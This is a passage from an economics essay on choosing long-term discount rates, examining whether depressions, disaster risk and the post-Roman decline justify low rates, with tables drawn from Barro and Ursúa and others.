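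The adjustment applies only to convenience. Investors also accept a low yield because a bond keeps paying when other assets fail, and a project that shares this quality should keep the low rate. The two effects are hard to separate, and the historical averages for Britain and the United States include both. This is a reason to treat 1.7% and 2.2% as somewhat low for a project that resembles a bond only in having safe benefits.

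### People who are not yet born

People who are not yet born cannot bid for bonds or leases today, so none of these returns reflects how much they would want us to spend on their behalf. The US budget office accepted a version of this point when it recommended a wide range of rates for policies that affect later generations. It said that for very long periods "no comparable private rates exist" (quoted in Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel).

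Long leases don't remove the difficulty. A couple who pay extra for a freehold may never think about the tenants of 2120. They may only expect the next buyer to pay extra too, and that buyer may expect the same of the one after. At most, the extra they pay shows how much people value an asset they can sell or leave to their children, not how much they would sacrifice for strangers.

The best reply is that a market return can be useful even if it doesn't represent anyone's preferences. Suppose the present generation has decided, on ethical grounds, to spend $100,000 on people a century from now. If an equally safe fund would earn more than the sea wall's 2.3%, those people would be better off with the fund, whatever their time preference. Once the amount has been chosen on ethical grounds, the market return determines which gift is better.

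This works only if the fund can be left alone for a century, and no government can bind its successors to do that. Without the fund, the alternative to building the wall is consumption today. There is then no special reason to use the market return, and the decision depends on how much weight present people should give to future people.

Economists who work on discounting seem to draw on both kinds of reasoning. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, they recommended rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of about 2.3%. Most respondents did not simply follow the Ramsey formula when they chose a rate, so the agreement around 2% doesn't come from a shared method. But the respondents knew what markets had paid, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the bond estimates. A survey of discounting specialists also gives economists most of the say on a partly ethical question.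 Nesje, Freeman and colleagues have since included philosophers in such a survey, and argue that broader deliberation can build support for climate action across disciplines.

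## The argument from economic depressions

Farmer and colleagues close their 2014 paper with an argument for a low discount rate that doesn't depend on their interest-rate model. It has four steps:

1. Real interest rates are usually closely related to economic growth.
2. Long downturns have happened. By their count, the Great Depression lasted 15 years, and the fall of Rome started a depression in western Europe that lasted almost a thousand.
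3. Downturns like these may happen again.
4. People who plan for the distant future therefore shouldn't assume that growth will make their descendants rich, and should discount at a low rate.

They criticize the view that the world can wait to act on climate change because richer descendants will solve the problem easily. They call for "some skepticism" of this view, while Masoliver and colleagues call for "extreme skepticism" in an otherwise almost identical passage. Neither paper specifies how deep or long a downturn must be to count as a depression, or offers evidence for the first step.

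### Real rates in the 1930s

Real interest rates in the United States were very high in the worst years of the Depression. Consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, so even a lender who charged 1% interest made a large gain in purchasing power. The table uses average yearly rates on short-term Treasury debt.

| Year | Nominal rate | Inflation | Real rate | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
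| 1930 | 2.2% | -2% | 5% | -9% |
| 1931 | 1.4% | -9% | 11% | -6% |
| 1932 | 0.9% | -10% | 12% | -13% |
| 1933 | 0.5% | -5% | 6% | -1% |
| 1934 | 0.3% | 3% | -3% | 11% |
| 1935 | 0.1% | 2% | -2% | 9% |
| 1936 | 0.1% | 1% | -1% | 13% |
| 1937 | 0.4% | 4% | -3% | 5% |
| 1938 | 0.1% | -2% | 2% | -3% |

In these nine years, the real rate was positive whenever output fell and negative whenever it grew, which is the opposite of what the first step requires.

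Farmer and colleagues' ten-year measure gives a similar result. A long-term Treasury bond bought in 1929 yielded about 3.6%, and prices fell by about 2% a year over the following decade. The real rate was therefore about 5.6%, more than twice the American average of 2.6%. The paper's data already include the start of the Depression, which raised that average.

Schmelzing counts the sharp rise in real rates during the Depression and the surge after the oil shocks as the two outliers of the 20th century.

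These are ex post rates. If lenders in 1931 expected stable prices, they expected to earn only 1% or 2%, and economists disagree about how much of the deflation people expected. But a fund that held Treasury bills in those years earned a high real return, whatever its managers had expected.

Real returns on short-term government bills have typically been negative during economic crises. In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) define a crisis as a fall of at least 10% in consumption or output per person from peak to trough. In the 58 consumption crises with suitable data, the real return on bills averaged -5.1% a year, with a median of -2.3%, compared with an ordinary return of about 1%.

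Inflation seems to be the main reason real returns were low in these crises, with a median of 6.6% compared with 4.2% in the full records. Some of the worst returns may also be errors. In Peru, prices rose 29-fold in 1989 while bank deposits paid a reported 1,100% a year. If that figure is a true yearly return, depositors lost 58% of their purchasing power. But if banks paid a twelfth of it each month and depositors reinvested the interest, their money grew about 2,500-fold, far more than prices did. Barro and Ursúa think mistakes of this kind usually make real returns look too low.

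A depression alone doesn't determine whether real interest rates rise or fall. Crises that came with war or inflation tended to have negative real rates, while the American slump of the early 1930s came with deflation and had high ones.

### Growth and interest rates over longer periods

A few unusual years aren't enough to show whether rates follow growth in the long run. In *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?*, Hamilton (2015) describes a study with three co-authors that covers 20 countries, with data for some starting in 1800. They calculated the ex ante real rate by subtracting inflation forecasts from central bank interest rates, then compared it with output growth.

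| Comparison | Correlation | After leaving out a few cases |
|---|---|---|
| US expansions, 1969–2007 | negative | modestly positive without the short expansion that ended in 1981 |
| US business cycles, 1873–2007 | 0.23 | -0.23 without the cycles that ended in 1920 and 1948 |
| 30-year averages across countries, 1984–2014 | 0.42 | negative without Australia |

In each comparison, dropping one or two cases changes the sign. Hamilton concludes that explanations of the long-run real rate should not center on growth, and gives more weight to financial regulation, inflation trends, bubbles and changes in people's patience.

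The seven-century data support the same conclusion, since real rates fell while growth rose. Rogoff and colleagues also found a negative correlation between real rates and population growth, except during the Black Death, when population and real rates fell together. They think the positive link between growth and rates appeared only in the second half of the 20th century.

However, this evidence is weaker than seven centuries of data might suggest, because the analysis removes all movements shorter than 100 years, which leaves about seven separate observations. A long fall in default risk could also hide a positive effect of growth. If growth pushed rates up by two percentage points while lower default risk pushed them down by ten, the data would show rates falling as growth rose.

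The best evidence for a link between growth and real interest rates concerns expected growth. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested whether expected growth raises real rates, because they wanted to know whether bond markets could reveal expectations about advanced AI. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over horizons of 10, 15 and 20 years.

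Chow and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have few independent data points. American yields start in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, so the ten-year comparison covers little more than two separate decades. The researchers therefore also looked at how real rates moved when forecasters changed their predictions of long-term growth. For a wider group of countries, they estimated real rates by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from nominal yields. In these tests too, higher expected growth was associated with higher real rates.

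They also offer a way to reconcile this with the 1930s. Over a business cycle, a real rate that is too high lowers growth by reducing borrowing and spending. Over decades this effect fades, and people who expect to be richer save less, which raises rates. On this account, high real rates helped cause the Depression and are weak evidence of how rates would respond to a century of stagnation.

In theory, even the long-run link between growth and interest rates can fail. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which people differ and AI automates most work. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%.

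A region in a depression could face high real interest rates for as long as other regions prospered, because lenders can move their money across borders. Silicon Continent's *r without g* similarly warns that if AI speeds up growth worldwide and Europe adopts it slowly, European governments could face higher interest rates without the growth to pay for them.

The first step is therefore plausible for expected growth over several decades, but much too weak to support the whole argument. However, Farmer and colleagues' argument does not need it. If a depression makes our descendants poor, an extra dollar will do them more good, whatever bonds pay at the time. The Ramsey formula includes this effect directly, since lower growth means a lower discount rate.

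### Saving against disaster

The risk of a depression also lowers the safe rate, even in years without one. People who fear a disaster want savings that will survive it, so they accept a lower return on safe assets. This argument requires an estimate of how often disasters happen and how bad they are, but it doesn't require any historical relationship between growth and interest rates.

Barro and Ursúa found 95 consumption crises in the 24 countries with the best data, and 152 output crises in 36 countries. The average consumption crisis took 3.6 years to reach its lowest point and reduced consumption per person by 22%. Dividing the 95 crises by the 2,620 years in which countries were not already in one gives a 3.6% chance that a country enters a consumption crisis in a given year.

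The next table covers consumption crises in a wider group of 35 countries, some with incomplete records.

| Period | Crises | Average fall in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 21 | 16% |
| First World War | 20 | 24% |
| 1920s | 11 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 18 | 21% |
| Spanish Civil War and late 1930s | 3 | 23% |
| Second World War | 23 | 34% |
| After the Second World War | 38 | 18% |

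The largest falls happened in wartime. Consumption per person fell by 64% in Japan and Greece during the Second World War, and by 68% in Taiwan. The American falls between 1929 and 1933 were smaller, at 29% for output per person and 21% for consumption, according to NBER's *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870* (2008).

To see how this lowers the safe rate, suppose a disaster reduces consumption by a fraction b and has a yearly probability p. Leaving out a small term for ordinary fluctuations, the Ramsey formula becomes

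$$r = \delta + \eta g - p\left[(1-b)^{-\eta} - 1\right]$$

Here g is growth in a year without a disaster, and η now also measures risk aversion. (Barro and Ursúa use a more general model that separates the two roles of η, but risk enters their formula for the safe rate in the same way.)

After a 22% fall, people consume 78% of what they otherwise would have. If η is 2, an extra dollar then does them 1/0.78², or 1.64, times as much good. A safe dollar due next year therefore has a 3.6% chance of being worth 64% more than usual, which raises its expected value by 2.3% and lowers the safe rate by 2.3 percentage points.

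| Risk aversion (η) | Good done by a dollar after a 22% fall, relative to normal | Reduction in the safe rate | Part due to lower average growth | Part due to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.0 points | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 2.3 points | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 4.0 points | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 6.1 points | 3.2 | 3.0 |

With a growth rate of 2.5% in normal years, an η of 2 and no pure time preference, the discount rate falls from 5% to 2.7%. A payment of $1 million due in a century is then worth $68,000 today instead of $6,700.

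The last two columns matter because most people who use the Ramsey formula put in average growth, which already includes past disasters, so they should subtract only the part of the reduction that is due to risk. At an η of 2, that part is 0.7 points, less than a third of the full reduction.

People also got richer despite the disasters in this record. In 21 countries with long records, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.0% a year from 1870 to 2006, including the years of crisis. It grew by 1.2% a year even between 1914 and 1947, despite two world wars and the Depression. Bad decades are therefore worth worrying about, but the record since 1870 gives little reason to expect that people a century from now will be no richer than we are.

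### How much the estimate depends on its inputs

Using one average fall of 22% understates the effect, because the worst disasters matter far more than the typical one. If η is 2, a dollar does four times as much good after a 50% fall but only 1.2 times as much after a 10% fall. Barro and Ursúa therefore use the size of every recorded crisis. They set risk aversion at 3.5, and the table shows how much the safe rate falls when their formula includes different groups of crises.

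| Crises included | Number | Yearly chance | Average fall | Reduction in the safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95 | 3.6% | 22% | 10.5 points |
| Rich countries only (OECD) | 57 | 2.9% | 22% | 8.2 points |
| Falls of 40% or more | 11 | 0.4% | 51% | 6.0 points |
| Falls that persist after smoothing the data | 43 | 1.7% | 23% | 4.5 points |
| Countries not fighting a war | 66 | 2.4% | 17% | 2.4 points |

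If every fall were 22%, the reduction would be 5.0 points, so the variation in size doubles the effect. Eleven crises account for more than half of the total, and ordinary recessions hardly affect it. Excluding countries at war reduces the total by three quarters, so the estimate depends mostly on the chance of another war as destructive as the two world wars.

The frequency also depends on the threshold. In an earlier study, Barro counted only falls of 15% or more in a less complete set of output data. He found that the chance of such a fall was 1.7% a year and that the average fall was 29%. Barro and Ursúa (2012), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, later extended the data to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for output. They found that a model based on the recorded disasters still matched the average extra return on shares.

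Barro and Ursúa's model shows that fear of disaster can have a large effect on the safe rate, but it can't independently confirm that the rate should be low, because they fitted it to past returns. They chose a risk aversion of about 3.5 because it reproduces the gap between the returns on shares and bills. They then set pure time preference (δ) so that the safe rate came out at 1%, close to its historical average. This required a δ of 4.5%, far above the median of 0.5% in the survey of discounting specialists.

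Subtracting these reductions from a market rate would count the risk of disasters twice. If investors fear disasters, government bond yields are already lower, so a 2% bond yield does not need a further 2.3-point reduction. The adjustment applies to a rate built up from ethics and expected growth, and it helps explain why the Ramsey formula often gives a higher rate than safe bonds pay.

### Short disasters and lasting decline

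A risk of disaster can lower the discount rate without making it fall as the horizon lengthens. In the model used by Barro and Ursúa, a disaster this year doesn't change the chance of one next year, so the expected number of disasters grows in proportion to time, from 0.36 in a decade to 3.6 in a century. The risk lowers the annual discount rate by the same amount at every horizon, so there is no reason to use a lower rate for 2200 than for 2050.

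Their model also treats every fall as permanent, which is too pessimistic. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, allowed for recovery using data on 24 countries over more than a century. In the average disaster, consumption fell by about 30% over six years, and roughly half of that loss was later recovered. A later version of the paper reports that this pattern makes the predicted extra return on shares substantially smaller than in simpler models.

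The American recovery from the Depression was more complete. Barro and Ursúa note that a straight line drawn through US output before 1914 also fits the data after 1950, so the Depression had no visible effect on the long-run path. They describe this as almost unique to the United States. For someone in 1929 valuing a benefit due in 2029, the Depression would have mattered very little.

Recovery changes how the discount rate varies with the horizon. The next table starts from a rate of 4%, with growth of 2%, an η of 2 and no pure time preference. It adds different risks and gives the constant rate that would produce the same present value. For simplicity, each fall of 22% happens at once, and any recovery comes ten years later.

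| Type of downturn | 10 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Permanent falls of 22%, with a 3.6% yearly chance | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| The same falls, half reversed | 1.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| The same falls, fully reversed | 1.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Growth stops forever, with a 0.05% yearly chance | 4.0% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

When economies recover from disasters, the discount rate rises with the horizon, because only the disasters shortly before a given date still affect people living then. Crises like those since 1870 are therefore a better argument for low rates over the next few decades than over the next few centuries.

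A permanent end to growth has the opposite effect. A yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 makes almost no difference to the discount rate over ten years, but it lowers the rate by nearly two points over 200 years. The rate falls because, as in Weitzman's argument, most of the present value eventually comes from the futures in which growth stopped early, since people are poorest in them. Unlike the risk of another Great Depression, the risk of permanent stagnation therefore supports a discount rate that declines with time.

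The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and John Wallis give some reason to think that long declines have become less likely. In *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance* (2017), they find that economies did better over the long run mainly because they shrank less often and less severely, with faster growth in good years contributing less. This is encouraging if the change is permanent. But it also means modern prosperity depends on avoiding long periods of shrinking, and nobody knows whether the institutions that prevent them will last for centuries.

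### What happened after Rome fell

The 1-in-2,000 chance in the table corresponds to one collapse on the scale of Rome's in about 2,000 years of western European history. It is a guess based on a single event, and counting other regions or earlier collapses could give a different number.

Historians also disagree about how bad the post-Roman decline was. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins uses remains such as pottery, coins and roof tiles to argue that living standards in the western provinces collapsed. In Britain, they fell below their level before the Roman conquest. Others, including Chris Wickham, emphasize how much regions differed, and much of the eastern empire stayed prosperous into the sixth century. Skeletons from several parts of Europe suggest that people grew taller after Roman rule ended, perhaps because a smaller population had more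 land and meat per person.

Almost a thousand years is hard to defend as the length of one depression. Towns, trade and population were growing again in much of western Europe by the 11th century, and in some places earlier. Income stayed low for much longer than it took to fall.

This distinction matters because the Ramsey formula uses the rate of growth. The economist Angus Maddison estimated, very roughly, that western European income per person was about a quarter lower in the year 1000 than in the year 1. Spread over the whole millennium, income fell by 0.03% a year. Even if the whole decline happened within two centuries, income fell by only 0.15% a year, which gives a discount rate of -0.3% when η is 2 and δ is zero.

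The Roman case is therefore a reason to take a near-zero rate seriously for the worst futures, but it does not support the strongly negative long-run rates that the interest-rate model produced for countries such as Spain.

The historical record gives even less support to the claim that market rates follow growth. Governments in the 14th and 15th centuries paid real interest of around 11% on long-term loans, although income per person was growing by only about 0.3% a year. A bond market in a future dark age might well offer high rates, if only because lenders could trust few borrowers to repay.

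### When a depression also reduces the benefits

The calculations so far assume that a project delivers the same benefit in good times and bad. A sea wall may deliver less after a long depression, because there would probably be fewer buildings behind it, and in a collapse people might abandon the coast. Defenders of a higher discount rate can therefore argue that although a depression makes descendants needier, it also reduces the benefit they get from the wall.

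Which effect is larger depends on η and on how much of the benefit remains. The table shows how the risk changes the right discount rate for a benefit that planners forecast without allowing for disasters. It again uses a 3.6% yearly chance of a permanent 22% fall, with an η of 2.

| Share of the benefit left after each fall | Worth of that benefit relative to no disaster | Change in the discount rate |
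|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.64 | -2.3 points |
| 78% (shrinks with the economy) | 1.28 | -1.0 points |
| 61% | 1.00 | none |
| 0% | 0 | +3.6 points |

If the wall's benefit shrinks in proportion to consumption, the risk of disaster still lowers the discount rate, but by less than half as much. At an η of 1, which Stern uses, the shrinking benefit would exactly cancel the effect of disaster risk on the discount rate, so the risk of depressions gives his approach no additional reason to value such benefits. The objection therefore succeeds only for projects that lose much more of their value than the economy does, or for people who put η at 1 or below.

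The alternative investment may do badly in a depression too. Barro and Ursúa have share prices for 54 consumption crises. Real share prices fell in 42 of them, by an average of 33%. Government bills also lost purchasing power in the typical crisis. A flood-repair fund could therefore lose value in the same years as the property it was meant to repair, which weakens the case for choosing the fund over the wall.

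Some projects are worth most in bad times. Suppose a grain reserve delivers $1,000 worth of food next year if there is a disaster, and nothing otherwise. With a 3.6% chance of disaster, it delivers $36 on average. If disaster means a 22% fall in consumption and η is 2, that $36 is worth $59 of ordinary consumption. If it means a 50% fall, the same $36 is worth $144. Like fire insurance, such a reserve can be a good investment even if it loses money on average.

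Farmer and colleagues seem to reason similarly about the environment. They left out any connection between environmental damage and the economy, and they expect including it would push the discount rate closer to zero. That is right if climate change is a disaster that makes people poor, as Giglio and colleagues argue, but not if its damage grows with output, as in Nordhaus's model.
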